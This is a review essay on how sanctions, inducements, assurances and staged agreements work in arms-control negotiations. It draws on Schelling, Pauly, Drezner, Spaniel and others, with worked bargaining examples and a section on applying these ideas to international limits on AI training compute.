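# Sanctions and Conditional Offers in Staged Arms-Control Negotiations, and Their Use for Limits on AI Training

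## How sanctions and conditional offers are combined

A government can try to get another state to give up a weapon or limit a dangerous technology without going to war. It can impose sanctions, which are penalties meant to change the other state's conduct, such as a trade ban, an asset freeze or a refusal to sell some technology. It can also offer something in return for compliance, such as talks, fuel, trade or a promise not to attack. Governments often do both. Researchers call the state that applies the pressure and makes the offers the "sender", and the state it wants to influence the "target".

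People have long disagreed about whether the offers help, and they can draw opposite lessons from the same case. In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. *Bombs, Carrots, and Sticks*, by Cortright and Lopez, treats this as a success for sanctions and incentives used together. The speaker in *The Art of the Nuclear Deal*, a seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, used the same decision to illustrate the claim that inducements can work without sanctions and that sanctions can weaken them. Vice President Dick Cheney credited the war in Iraq. The Korea Economic Institute compares Libya with North Korea, where years of economic incentives and penalties seem to have failed.

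There is a further worry. If governments pay states for stopping, some states may start for the money.

### Sanctions, inducements, assurances and guarantees

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over its support for terrorism, and suspended them after Libya agreed in 1998 to hand over the suspects in the bombing of an airliner.

An export control is a legal restriction on selling a good or service abroad. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, Biddle (2020) distinguishes coercion, which leaves the opponent a decision, from brute force, which requires none. Denying access to something can be brute force in this sense, so an export control meant only to keep a good out of a rival's hands isn't a sanction, though it can feel like one to the target. It becomes a sanction when the sender wants the target to change its conduct.

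An inducement is a benefit that the sender promises or gives in return for a change of conduct. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea stopped producing plutonium, and the United States, South Korea and Japan promised it fuel oil and new reactors.

An assurance is a promise not to carry out the threatened punishment if the target complies. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes how American and British officials worked in 2003 to convince Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, that his country would not be the next Iraq.

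A security guarantee is a promise either to refrain from attacking a state (a negative guarantee) or to help defend it (a positive one). When Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil, five nuclear powers pledged not to use nuclear weapons against it and to respect its borders. Cortright and Lopez call these pledges both "assurances" and "guarantees", but none of them was a promise to fight for Ukraine.

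Sanctions relief is the hardest measure to classify. It is usually called an inducement, but Pauly objects that lifting a sanction only ends a punishment, so a promise to lift one is really an assurance. The distinction matters in practice. A target that gets only relief is roughly back where it stood before the sanctions, so other states have little reason to copy it, whereas a target that gets two new reactors ends up better off than it was before.

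### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence keeps a state from starting something, while compellence makes it stop or undo what it has already started. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the term "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and thought it was much harder than deterrence.

To deter, a sender announces what will happen to anyone who crosses a line, and acts only if someone does. To compel, it usually has to act first, keep going until the target gives way, and accept its own losses in the meantime. It has to set a deadline, since otherwise the target can always put off complying. It also has to specify how much is enough. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far. Schelling adds that if compliance means years of good behaviour, the sender needs some pledge or hostage, or a punishment that it can resume.

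Sanctions against an existing weapons programme are compellence, while the threat of sanctions against a state without one is deterrence. The same law can be used for both, but it may work well for one and badly for the other.

Offers suit compellence because giving in to it hurts a government's pride. The government backs down in public, whereas one that gives in to deterrence saves face because outsiders cannot tell whether the threat was why it held back. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who argues that senders underestimate how much targets care about losing face and offer too little to make up for it. An offer can partly compensate the target for backing down, and it gives the target's leaders something to show at home.

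Rewards are less useful for deterrence, because the target has nothing yet to dismantle, and they may do harm. *Economic Rewards versus Economic Sanctions in International Relations*, a game theory paper, finds that when senders offer payments, targets can bluff to extort larger ones. It also finds that under sanctions, a target can act tough so that the sender doesn't bother trying. The danger of bluffing alone therefore doesn't settle which tool is better.

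Deterrent and compellent threats both need assurances. "One more step and I shoot" only deters someone who believes he will live if he stands still. Schelling adds that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise hold that a sender needs credible assurances as well as credible threats, though making a promise credible is a separate problem. Pauly, in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, warns that pressing North Korea to disarm, a compellent goal, can undermine deterrence there. A promise of safety ought therefore to help both deterrence and compellence, while a promise of payment might help compellence but weaken deterrence.

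### Four ways to combine pressure and offers

In the most familiar sequence, the sender imposes sanctions, waits for them to do damage, and states its conditions for relief once the target seems ready to talk. The Libyan case roughly fits this pattern. After the UN suspended its sanctions, the United States kept its own, and American officials told the Libyans that it would lift them when Libya gave up its weapons programmes.

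A sender can also apply sanctions and make offers at the same time. The sanctions stay in force while a written schedule states which of them will be lifted for each step the target takes. O'Sullivan and Haass (2000), in *Engaging Problem Countries*, call such a schedule a road map and cite the one the United States used in normalising relations with Vietnam. They recommend that every law imposing a sanction also list the acts that would end it. They warn that a road map also binds the sender, and that the process can collapse if Washington misses its own steps. An agreement is staged when each side's next step depends on the other's last one, as in a road map. Such an agreement may include a snapback, a procedure for quickly restoring lifted sanctions after a violation.

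Offers can also come first, with sanctions held in reserve. In November 2004, Iran agreed to suspend uranium enrichment temporarily, and Britain, France and Germany promised it investment and technology, while the United States pressed for wider international sanctions. Cortright and Lopez argue that any incentive should have at least a latent threat of sanctions behind it. O'Sullivan and Haass say the European Union's earlier "critical dialogue" with Iran failed because it had no credible threat behind it, as the Europeans did not want to risk their business there.

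Finally, governments sometimes hold talks while keeping restrictions in place that they refuse to negotiate over. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. They kept these restrictions during the American-Soviet missile talks, where lifting them was not on offer.

People call all of these "carrots and sticks", but only some include a conditional offer, meaning an inducement, an assurance or an invitation to talks that takes effect only if the target takes a stated step. A road map includes one from the start. Pressure includes one only once the sender states what the target must do to end it. Pauly recalls that when someone asked a senior American official in 2003 what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq, the official replied, "Take a number," which gave Iran no demand to comply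 with.

An offer that comes first is conditional if the sender withholds the benefit until the target takes the required step. If the sender provides the benefit without that condition and hopes the target will respond, O'Sullivan and Haass call it unconditional engagement, which they recommend mainly for contacts with a country's private sector and civil society. When restrictions are fixed, talks held alongside them may include offers about other things, but no concession by the target will get the restrictions lifted. The failure of such talks is therefore very little evidence about whether an offer of relief would have worked.

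### What counts as success

Whether the 1994 deal with North Korea succeeded depends on the standard used. It worked as a freeze for years, with monitors verifying that plutonium production had stopped. It fell short as a rollback, the dismantling of what a state has already built, because the spent fuel stayed in the country and North Korea resumed reprocessing it after the agreement broke down. It also failed to secure lasting compliance, since evidence of an undisclosed uranium enrichment programme had surfaced by 2002. Whether it deterred other states depends on how their governments interpreted it, and they may have drawn any lesson from it.

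Iraq in the 1990s is just as awkward. O'Sullivan and Haass, writing in 2000, listed it among the disappointments, with Saddam Hussein defying inspectors and shrugging off the sanctions. Cortright and Lopez, writing after the invasion had turned up no prohibited weapons, called it a success story, because the sanctions had starved Iraq of the money and parts it needed to rearm. I see no contradiction here

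Each pair of writers counted something different. The sanctions denied Iraq the means to rearm, which is close to what Biddle calls brute force, but they did not win its lasting cooperation, which would have been compellence.

Researchers can agree that a rollback happened and still disagree about its cause. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and Cortright and Lopez say that inducements and conciliatory gestures mattered more there than pressure. Pauly, working from the apartheid government's own documents, says that its leaders did not want to hand the weapons to the Black-majority government that would follow them. If he is right, neither the sanctions nor the offers explain the decision.

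Estimates of how often coercive threats succeed depend on how researchers count. Pauly collects three estimates for American threats, 18, 29 and 31 percent, which differ for this reason. Biddle reports Downes's conclusion, from five studies, that compellence works about 35 percent of the time. Pauly counts a partial concession as a success, so a stricter definition would yield fewer successes. All of these figures cover coercive threats in general and are not success rates for sanctions.

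The same caution applies to the Fourth Freedom Forum's *Positive Inducements in International Statecraft*. This review of case studies and statistical research concludes that incentives work better than sanctions and that the two together work better than either alone. Cortright and Lopez reached a similar view, but Cortright was president of the forum at the time, so the two works do not independently confirm each other.

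### Why the question has reached AI

Frontier AI training, which produces the most capable AI models, usually takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. A handful of companies design and make the best chips, and they depend on factories and machinery in a few places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. A few governments can therefore agree to supply a buyer or cut it off. Chips also make a limit on training measurable. Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations, and a compute threshold limits the total FLOP that a developer may use to train one model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP. Above that level, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses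 systemic risk and puts extra duties on its developer. Other states could offer a state chips in return for a promise not to exceed a threshold, or withhold chips if it did not make that promise. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it may be trying to change China's conduct or only to deny it the chips.

### The evidence and the problem of selection

No state has yet traded a limit on AI training for chips, so the evidence is indirect, and each kind has a weakness. Bargaining theory can show which arguments are consistent, given assumptions about what governments want and know, but real governments may not fit those assumptions. Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause because they assign threats and offers at random, but their subjects are students or survey respondents with little at stake. Documents from historical negotiations reveal motives,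 and for Iraq there are even recordings of Saddam's meetings with his advisers. However, there are few such negotiations, and they differ from one another in many ways. The record of chip restrictions and AI talks with China is the most relevant evidence, though it covers the shortest period. Draft agreements to limit AI training show what a deal might contain, but none has been tried.

Statistical studies cover the most cases but are the most affected by selection bias, because governments end up imposing sanctions mostly on states that are hard to influence. A state that fears sanctions and can do without the prohibited activity gives in when threatened or never starts, so there is no sanction to count. Suppose a government threatens ten states with sanctions and seven back down. It sanctions the other three, and one of them gives in. A study of imposed sanctions would find a success rate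 of one in three, although the policy worked on eight of the ten states.

Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, argued that earlier studies had made this mistake by looking only at sanctions that governments had imposed. He built a statistical model that estimates jointly whether sanctions are imposed and whether they succeed. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) applies the idea to nuclear weapons. It argues that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the American threat credible by writing it into law, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear programmes but have not halted those already under way. Schelling called the first aim deterrence and the second compellence.

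This correction can overstate how well sanctions work if researchers credit the threat of sanctions for every country that shows no sign of seeking the bomb. Some of the seven states that backed off may never have wanted it. In a roundtable held by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF on a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, reviewers praised him for taking selection into account but acknowledged that the effects of sanctions are hard to observe when leaders anticipate them.

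Selection also makes it hard to judge how well offers work. Senders may save offers for targets that already seem ready to deal, which would make offers look more effective than they are. Or they may turn to offers only after sanctions have failed and the most stubborn targets remain, which would have the opposite effect.

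## Bargaining theory on compliance and deterrence

A government under sanctions has to decide whether to give up its weapons programme before it knows what the sender will do next. If it refuses, the sanctions continue, but if it complies, it loses the programme and has to hope that the sender will lift the sanctions and deliver what it promised. Bargaining theorists therefore treat compliance as a gamble and try to work out how likely the sender must be to keep its promises for the target to comply.

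### When a target complies

Let V be what the programme is worth to the target, S what the sanctions cost it, and R what the inducement is worth, all in the same units. Let q be the probability, as the target sees it, that relief and reward will follow if it complies. Refusing leaves the target with V − S. Complying brings it R with probability q, and −S with probability 1 − q, because a target that the sender cheats has lost its programme and still lives under sanctions. The target therefore complies if

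q × (R + S) > V

As an invented example, suppose the target values its programme at 8 and relief from sanctions at 6. Sanctions alone then fail, even if the target is certain that complying would end them. If the sender adds a reward worth 4, complying can bring the target 10 in total, and it accepts if q is above 0.8. If q is 0.7, the package is worth only 7 and the target refuses.

A target that doubts the sender's promises discounts the sanctions as well as the reward. Sanctions hurt whether or not the target trusts the sender, but they give it a reason to comply only to the extent that it expects compliance to end them. If q is zero, it expects no relief, so the sanctions give it no reason to comply.

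The inequality assumes that sanctions are certain to continue if the target refuses. If the target instead believes they will continue with probability p, the condition becomes q × R + (p + q − 1) × S > V. If it expects the same chance of punishment whether it complies or refuses, then p equals 1 − q, the sanctions term is zero, and harsher sanctions have no effect on its choice.

Monteiro, in *Why US Power Does Not Deter Challenges*, thinks America's newer enemies believe its threats but doubt that complying would keep them safe. He uses this to explain why the United States deterred Khrushchev, who had 3,000 intercontinental nuclear weapons, but could not stop Kim Jong-il, who had a handful of rudimentary warheads. The comparison is a bit unfair, since Washington was deterring Khrushchev but trying to compel Kim, which is harder anyway.

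A single q also doesn't distinguish a sender that lifts the sanctions but never delivers the reward from one that lifts them and reimposes them two years later. Pauly argues that targets worry first about whether relief will come at all, and that a deal is possible even if they doubt it will last. He calls compliance a gamble, and says that targets accept worse odds when the punishment for refusing is more severe. The inequality gives the same result. If the harm from sanctions in the example were 9 instead of 6, the target would need a q of only about 0.62. Pauly says that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under the threat of American force, although nobody had tried to reassure it. But it did so only partially, and then began looking for assurances.

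### The assurance dilemma

Raising S may lower q, so harsher sanctions do not always make compliance more likely. Pauly's "assurance dilemma" is that the steps a sender takes to make its threats more credible make its promise not to punish less credible. Suppose that in the example q starts at 0.85, so the package is worth 8.5 and the target complies. The sender then raises the cost of the sanctions to 9, which convinces the target that the sender is bent on punishment, and q falls to 0.6. The package is now worth 7.8, and the target no longer complies.

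A sender that was lying from the start may punish a state even after it complies. In 1941, for example, Japan kept its diplomats negotiating in Washington after it had decided on war. But honest senders can break their word too, and Pauly focuses mostly on them.

One cause is that senders usually want several things at once. South Africa's leaders in the 1980s saw no point in conceding on nuclear weapons because they expected the sanctions against apartheid to continue regardless. A sender's other aims can also block relief after a deal. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue in return for five American detainees. Iran kept its side of the bargain by freeing the prisoners, and the money moved to Qatar. Before Iran could spend any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

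Senders also lose control of their own coalitions. A president who wants severe sanctions recruits legislators and foreign governments, any of whom may later be able to block relief. In 2017 Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia over its interference in the 2016 election. Such a law creates the dilemma directly, because it makes a threat both more severe and harder to call off.

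Finally, if a target admits to a secret programme, the sender may conclude that it asked for too little or that it is dealing with a liar.

Pauly recommends attaching a separate punishment to each demand, keeping likely spoilers out of the bargaining, and showing the target how much the sender already knows, so that a confession reveals little. He thinks American governments neglect assurances. In their published national security strategies since 1987, he counts on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances. Even so, he finds that 15 of 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes with threats of sanctions or force won some concession, though he doesn't treat that count as a test of his theory.

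The formal model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, gives assurances a smaller role. In the model, threats are widely useful because they secure a better bargain for the state that makes them, whereas assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an assurance. Kydd and McManus model it as a promise that a state can make or leave out, while Pauly thinks that every coercive threat implies one, whether or not the target believes it.

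### Does power help or hurt?

Cebul and colleagues trace the problem to the sender's power. A strong sender would probably win a war, which makes its threats believable. But its strength also makes it easy to demand more later, so the target has to wonder whether today's concession is only the first. Their theory doesn't establish which effect is larger, but it does imply that strong states can ease this worry by building a reputation for leaving compliant targets alone.

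They tested this in March 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatened "active measures" if it refused. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal to divide a group of islands with Vietnam or had later pressed Vietnam for more.

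On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.40 and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.18. China's record of keeping the Vietnamese deal raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34 and had no measurable effect on belief in the threat. This supports the theory, since it suggests that a sender can gain trust without looking weak. Respondents were about 13 percent less willing to resist a China that had kept its word.

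But they were also less willing to resist a stronger China. Power damaged trust, as predicted, but on balance it still got China more of what it wanted. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so power had plenty of room to make the threat more convincing. They suggest that extra power might do more harm than good when the target already expects the threat to be carried out. That may well describe the United States and a small country under sanctions, but the experiment did not include such a case. The experiment supports the claim that q matters, but it included no reward and so provides no evidence about R.

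### Why adversaries seldom receive offers

Drezner (1999) notes that states rarely buy concessions from one another, while legislators trade favours constantly. If rewards can change a government's decision, states might be expected to offer them often, and *The trouble with carrots* tries to explain why they don't.

Part of his answer is transaction costs, meaning the costs of negotiating a bargain, checking that the other side has kept it and enforcing it. In August 1997 the United States accused Russia of a secret nuclear test after detecting unusual seismic activity in the Kara Sea. It maintained the charge for months, until outside experts examined the data and concluded that a nuclear explosion could not have caused the activity. When conduct is this hard to observe, a target can cheat and attribute the evidence to an earthquake, and a sender can accuse a target that has complied. Whichever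 side gets what it wants first also has little reason to keep its part of the bargain, and no court will force it to, so negotiators often divide a deal into steps.

The rest of his answer concerns what each side expects to happen afterwards. A payment to an adversary may strengthen it for the next dispute. In the late 1980s American officials withheld large-scale aid from Gorbachev's Soviet Union partly because they feared it would help Moscow go on subsidising Cuba and Nicaragua. Targets of threats reason the same way, since giving in may leave them facing a stronger opponent later. Drezner concludes that adversaries resist sanctions and are the most eager to accept rewards, but are also the states that senders least want to reward.

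A threat costs the sender nothing if it works and a lot if it fails, while a reward is expensive only if the target accepts it. Drezner therefore predicts that a sender will threaten an adversary first and offer it a reward only after the threat has failed. With an ally, he expects the sender to use the aid it already gives as leverage.

South Korea in 1975 fits this well. The United States discovered that its ally was trying to acquire the parts of a nuclear weapons programme, including a plant to reprocess spent fuel. South Korea asked for $1.5 billion in loans for its conventional forces, which the United States could have used as an inducement. Instead it refused the loans and threatened to cut off military credits and finance for nuclear power stations. By January 1976 South Korea had cancelled the plant. With North Korea in the 1990s, the United States threatened sanctions first and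 made its offer later.

Drezner reasoned that transaction costs should be lower between democracies because they are more open and find it harder to break promises. He tested this on 191 American attempts to influence other governments with aid between 1950 and 1992. The United States offered a reward in 59 percent of the cases involving democracies and 27 percent of the others. Offers to democracies failed 13 percent of the time, and offers to other governments 34 percent. But many of the democracies were also American allies, and he doesn't list alliance among his control variables, so the differences may reflect friendship as much as openness. Even so, about two-thirds of the offers to non-democracies succeeded, so their higher failure rate is not a good reason to avoid making them.

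Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, disputes the policy advice. He studied North Korea, South Korea and Libya, and concluded that inducements worked in all three, while sanctions worked only in South Korea and provoked escalation in the other two. Drezner's account of South Korea contradicts this, because he found no sign that Washington had offered Seoul any inducement during the talks. But Drezner also thinks that rewards work better than sanctions against an adversary, and is mainly explaining why governments try sanctions first.

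### Buying a concession or changing the target's interests

So far V has been fixed. Nincic (2006), in *The Logic of Positive Engagement*, argues that both sanctions and rewards can change it. He calls a reward that only buys a concession a "trading carrot". It adds to R, but the government still wants the programme as much as before. A "catalytic carrot" lowers V by changing the politics inside the target so that the government wants the programme less.

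Sanctions can also raise V. People may rally round a government that foreigners are attacking. Smugglers and protected producers profit from shortages and then back the leaders whose conduct keeps the sanctions in place. People also generally fight harder to keep something than to gain it, so they may value a programme more when outsiders threaten it. If the sanctions in the earlier example raised V from 8 to 11, a package worth 10 would fail even if the target trusted the sender completely.

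A trading carrot works only if the reward outweighs what the government gives up and both sides can deliver what they promise. Nincic adds, drawing on earlier research, that goods a country uses up make better rewards over time than the machinery to make them, because the country keeps needing more. The success of a catalytic carrot depends much more on circumstances. Nincic expects it to work mainly when a government is losing the support of people who profit from isolation and needs the support of people who want trade.

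This is a serious limitation, because a sender cannot easily tell whether a government has reached that point, and the government can see what the sender is trying to do and steer the benefits to its friends. Drezner leaves long-term engagement of this kind out of his definition of a carrot, because the sender asks for no specific concession in return. One can believe that trade slowly changes what governments want and still doubt that any particular offer will stop a weapons programme.

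### Deals in place of weapons

Formal models of nonproliferation start earlier, with a state that doesn't yet have the weapon. Spaniel (2019) analysed a game in which a state can pay to build nuclear weapons while it bargains indefinitely with a rival. If the rival can credibly threaten a preventive war, or if the weapons cost too much, the state doesn't build and the rival concedes nothing. The rival has to offer concessions only when the state would otherwise build, and it then offers them immediately.

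Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weapon would be worth 10 to the state and cost 7 to build. Building it would bring a net gain of 3, so the state would be better off accepting a deal worth slightly more than 3. The deal holds because the rival knows that the state would go back to building if the concessions stopped. It can break down if the situation changes but the terms stay the same. If technology spreads and the cost of building falls to 4, the net gain from the weapon rises to 6, and the state would then gain more by building than by keeping the old deal.

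In this model, a deal is always available when the threat to build weapons is real. Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*, a summary of Spaniel's work, concludes that any explanation of why weapons spread must explain why bargaining failed.

Bas and Coe offer one explanation in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). In their theory, two sides can make a deal only if they would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict. Intuitively, both can gain from a deal because it spares them the losses of fighting. Deals are most likely early, when one side's weapons programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success. They are unlikely in between, presumably because sanctions no longer deter cheating and an attack doesn't yet seem worthwhile.

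A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate attack, while an early one is backed only by sanctions. A late deal also has to be more generous, probably because the state has less left to spend on its weapon. In the earlier example, once the state has spent 5 of the 7 that its weapon costs, finishing takes only 2 more, so the programme is worth 8 to it, up from 3 at the outset. A state that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one and keep working.

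Waiting is dangerous, however. In another model, Bas and Coe work out what happens without a deal when one state can see only part of the other's weapons programme. The observer attacks when it thinks the weapon is imminent. Sometimes it is too late and the weapon takes it by surprise, and sometimes it may start a preventive war by mistake. A state that holds out for better terms therefore risks being attacked if its enemy misreads its progress or loses patience.

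### Do offers encourage new programmes?

Critics of conditional offers go further and argue that if a state gets a better deal by continuing its programme, another state might start one just to be rewarded for giving it up. Drezner raises a similar worry about South Korea. It pursued the bomb even though the United States had promised it $1.5 billion in military aid in 1971, so a further reward in 1975 would have been a reward for a covert programme.

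*Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) provides the best evidence that states use their nuclear programmes as bargaining leverage. Volpe asked why so many states acquire the means to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, the two routes to bomb material, but don't build a bomb. He argues that one reason is that the ability to build one is enough to give them leverage. Japan in the 1960s played up the possibility of building nuclear weapons to get Okinawa back from the United States, and Italy did so to get more military help. In 1975 the CIA predicted that some states would "exploit their threshold positions, as much or more than their actual capabilities."

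A state that uses its programme in this way also faces an assurance dilemma. As it gets closer to a bomb, its threat becomes more frightening, but others find it harder to believe that it will stop once it receives concessions. Volpe concludes that the state's leverage peaks when it first acquires enrichment or reprocessing capability, and that further progress brings smaller returns.

This doesn't fit easily with Bas and Coe, who expect later deals to be more generous. The difference may lie in who enforces the deal. In their model, the threat of attack restrains a state whose programme is nearly finished, so the state's own promise matters less. Where nobody would attack, Volpe's argument seems stronger, because the other side has little to rely on except that promise. In either case, a state can gain by getting well past the planning stage before it makes a deal.

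Volpe's cases show that states use a programme as leverage once they have it, but not that any state began one to win concessions. Japan also wanted nuclear energy, and North Korea had good reason to fear for its survival. It is much easier to find a government demanding large concessions for its programme than one that would never have had a programme without the prospect of concessions.

Another reply to the objection is that selling a programme need not be profitable. A government that wants only the money should start a programme if the payment it expects, discounted by the chance that it never arrives, exceeds the cost of the programme plus the cost of sanctions before the deal. Suppose the state that has spent 5 on its programme has also lost 3 to sanctions. A reward of 4 can persuade it to stop now, because the 5 and the 3 are gone whatever it does. But a second government would see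 that the state lost 8 and got back only 4, which gives it no financial reason to do the same.

The objection is therefore strongest when a programme is cheap to start, sanctions are slow or mild, and the reward leaves the target better off than if it had never begun. It also requires that other governments expect the same treatment and can convince whoever is offering the reward both that they could build the weapon and that they will stop. Few states can meet that last condition cheaply; according to Volpe, only a few dozen have ever built enrichment or reprocessing plants.

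The reply is weaker against a government that might actually want the weapon. Suppose a programme costs 6, including sanctions, and has an even chance of producing a weapon worth 10. The expected return is 5, so the government stays out. Now suppose a sender cannot tell a failing programme from a working one and would pay 4 for either. The government keeps the weapon if the programme works and sells the programme if it fails. Its expected return rises to 7, so it goes ahead. The payment changes the decision even though it is smaller than the programme's cost, because it insures the government against failure.

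Better intelligence would help here, since a sender could then refuse to offer concessions for a programme that is making no progress. Offering only sanctions relief would also help, but only partly, because a government thinking of starting a programme will fear sanctions less if it knows it can end them by stopping. The sender cannot remove that assurance without also removing the target's reason to comply, but it can make the years of sanctions before a deal damaging enough that no government would choose to go through them.

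## Theory on dividing an agreement into steps

In a single exchange, the target gives up its whole programme and the sender provides all the sanctions relief. One side has to go first and trust the other to do its part. If neither is willing to, they can divide the exchange into smaller steps.

Schelling illustrated the value of dividing an agreement into steps with two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second could keep the money, and since both know this, neither pays. If they split the million into many small payments, each can test the other and stop as soon as the other stops, so neither risks more than one small payment.

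### A worked example

Suppose sanctions relief is worth 12 to the target, its programme is worth 8, and the sender moves first. If both sides keep the bargain, the target gains 4. But once the sender has lifted the sanctions, the target can keep its programme too and gain 12. The sender expects this, so it leaves the sanctions in place.

The deal can instead be divided into four steps. At each step the sender provides relief worth 3, and the target then dismantles a part of the programme worth 2, so every completed step leaves the target 1 better off. If the target takes the first relief but keeps the first part, it saves 2. The sender then stops, and the target forfeits a gain of 1 from each of the three remaining steps, so cheating leaves it 1 worse off than complying. The sender loses relief worth 3 instead of 12.

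The target's incentive to comply weakens with every step because it has less future relief to lose. By the third step it already gains more by cheating than by complying, and at the fourth it loses nothing by cheating. A sender that expects the target to cheat at the fourth step won't provide relief for that step. The third step then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules it out, then the second, then the first, so a sender that works this out beforehand never starts.

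Adding more steps does not solve the problem. With forty steps, the target would gain only 0.2 by cheating at the last one, but it would still forfeit nothing. In practice, a government might pass up so small a gain to protect its reputation. That is a decent argument for small steps, but the target would then be complying because of its reputation rather than the schedule.

What does solve it is a benefit that continues after the last step and that the sender can stop, such as a supply of fuel. If that benefit is worth 3, cheating costs the target more than it gains at every step:

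| Step | Gain from cheating | Forfeited without the continuing benefit | Forfeited with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The remaining benefit has to stay large enough to keep the target from rebuilding. Fuel worth 0.3 a year for ten years is worth 3 at the start, ignoring discounting. After four years only 1.8 is left, and a target that could rebuild the last part for free would then do so. To prevent this, either the supply must have no fixed end or rebuilding must be expensive. The sender, in turn, has a reason to keep supplying fuel only while the target could still resume the programme.

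### Steps that nobody can undo

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, analysed a game in which two players can raise their level of cooperation or keep it the same, but can never lower it. They mention disarmament as an approximate example, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild. Neither player can go back on what it has done, even to punish the other, so the only punishment left is to refuse the next step. Cooperation therefore has to grow gradually, because players who cooperated fully at once would have nothing left to withhold. Lockwood and Thomas credit Schelling as perhaps the first to make this point.

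In one version of the game, each unit that a player contributes costs that player 1 and is worth λ to each of the two, where λ lies between 0.5 and 1. A player who contributes alone loses, but both gain if both contribute. Let δ be the weight that a player gives to the next period's payoff compared with this period's. The players can cooperate only if

δ > (1 − λ)/λ

If they are patient enough to meet this condition, their best plan is to make each step (1 − λ)/(δλ) times the size of the one before. With λ at 0.6 and δ at 0.9, they go about 26 percent of the way to full cooperation at the first step, 19 percent at the second and 14 percent at the third. They keep getting closer but never reach a last step, so cooperation does not unravel. If the game instead has a fixed final period and no bonus for finishing, nobody contributes anything.

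In a second, less encouraging version, each further concession is a greater sacrifice than the one before. When δ is 0.8, cooperation climbs towards 80 percent of the ideal level but stays below it. Closer to the ideal, another joint step would bring the players almost no benefit, while each would still gain noticeably by holding back. The gap between actual and ideal cooperation shrinks as the players become more patient but never closes. If disarmament works like this, a staged deal made up only of permanent steps would leave some of the weapons in place.

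### Who moves first

The party that moves second at the last step can cheat without penalty. In the worked example, the target moves second. If the target instead dismantled each part first, the sender would have no reason to provide the final relief, because the whole programme would already be gone.

Lockwood and Thomas find that moving at the same time is always at least as good as taking turns, but that the advantage disappears as players give more weight to the future. Their players are identical, whereas a sender and a target may differ in how easily they can reverse a step. It makes sense for the side that can take its step back to go first. A sender can reimpose a trade ban more easily than a target can rebuild a demolished plant, but it cannot take back cash that the target has spent.

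If neither side will lead, they can make each pair of moves together, which diplomats in the North Korean talks called "action for action".

### Reversible and permanent steps

Each side wants its own steps to be reversible and the other's to be permanent, because it could then undo its steps and keep what it has received. If the target switches off a reactor in exchange for cash, it can later restart the reactor and keep the cash. If the target instead demolishes the reactor and the sender only suspends a ban, the sender can reimpose the ban, and the target can no longer threaten to restart the reactor in response.

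An agreement made entirely of reversible steps lets either side respond to cheating immediately, but the sender gains little that will last beyond the next dispute. If every step is permanent, both sides keep what they have gained but can enforce the rest of the agreement only by withholding future steps.

Some reversibility seems to help. When Lockwood and Thomas let players take back a small part of their cooperation, cheating became more profitable and punishment became harsher, but the second effect mattered more. Players in their model see each other's moves perfectly, however, so nobody retaliates by mistake. Governments do misjudge each other's actions, as Washington did over the supposed Russian nuclear test, and a false accusation can do more damage when steps are easier to reverse.

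One compromise is for the parties to begin with steps that both sides can undo, such as sealing a plant and suspending a ban, and to demolish the plant and repeal the ban later. This makes the deal easy to start, but it leaves the riskiest steps for the end, when the parties have the least left to gain by keeping their word.

### Automatic relief and snapback

Sanctions relief is automatic if it takes effect as soon as inspectors confirm that the target has done its part, and discretionary if the sender's government must still approve it. Discretion lets the sender respond to events the agreement did not foresee, but it also lets the sender withhold relief over an unrelated dispute, so the target trusts the offer less.

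Vague terms cause the same problem. Schelling gives an example from 1950, when the agency running the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, said it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. This was hard to believe because the agency had never fixed the basic allotments, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country's share included a reward. Schelling recommends tying promises and threats to things both sides can see, even if the dividing line is somewhat arbitrary.

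Snapback makes relief reversible. It can also supply the continuing benefit that the last step needs, because the target benefits every year that a trade ban stays lifted. But the target may fear that the sender will use snapback after the programme is gone. Companies may also not invest in a country that could be under sanctions again next month, which makes the relief worth less.

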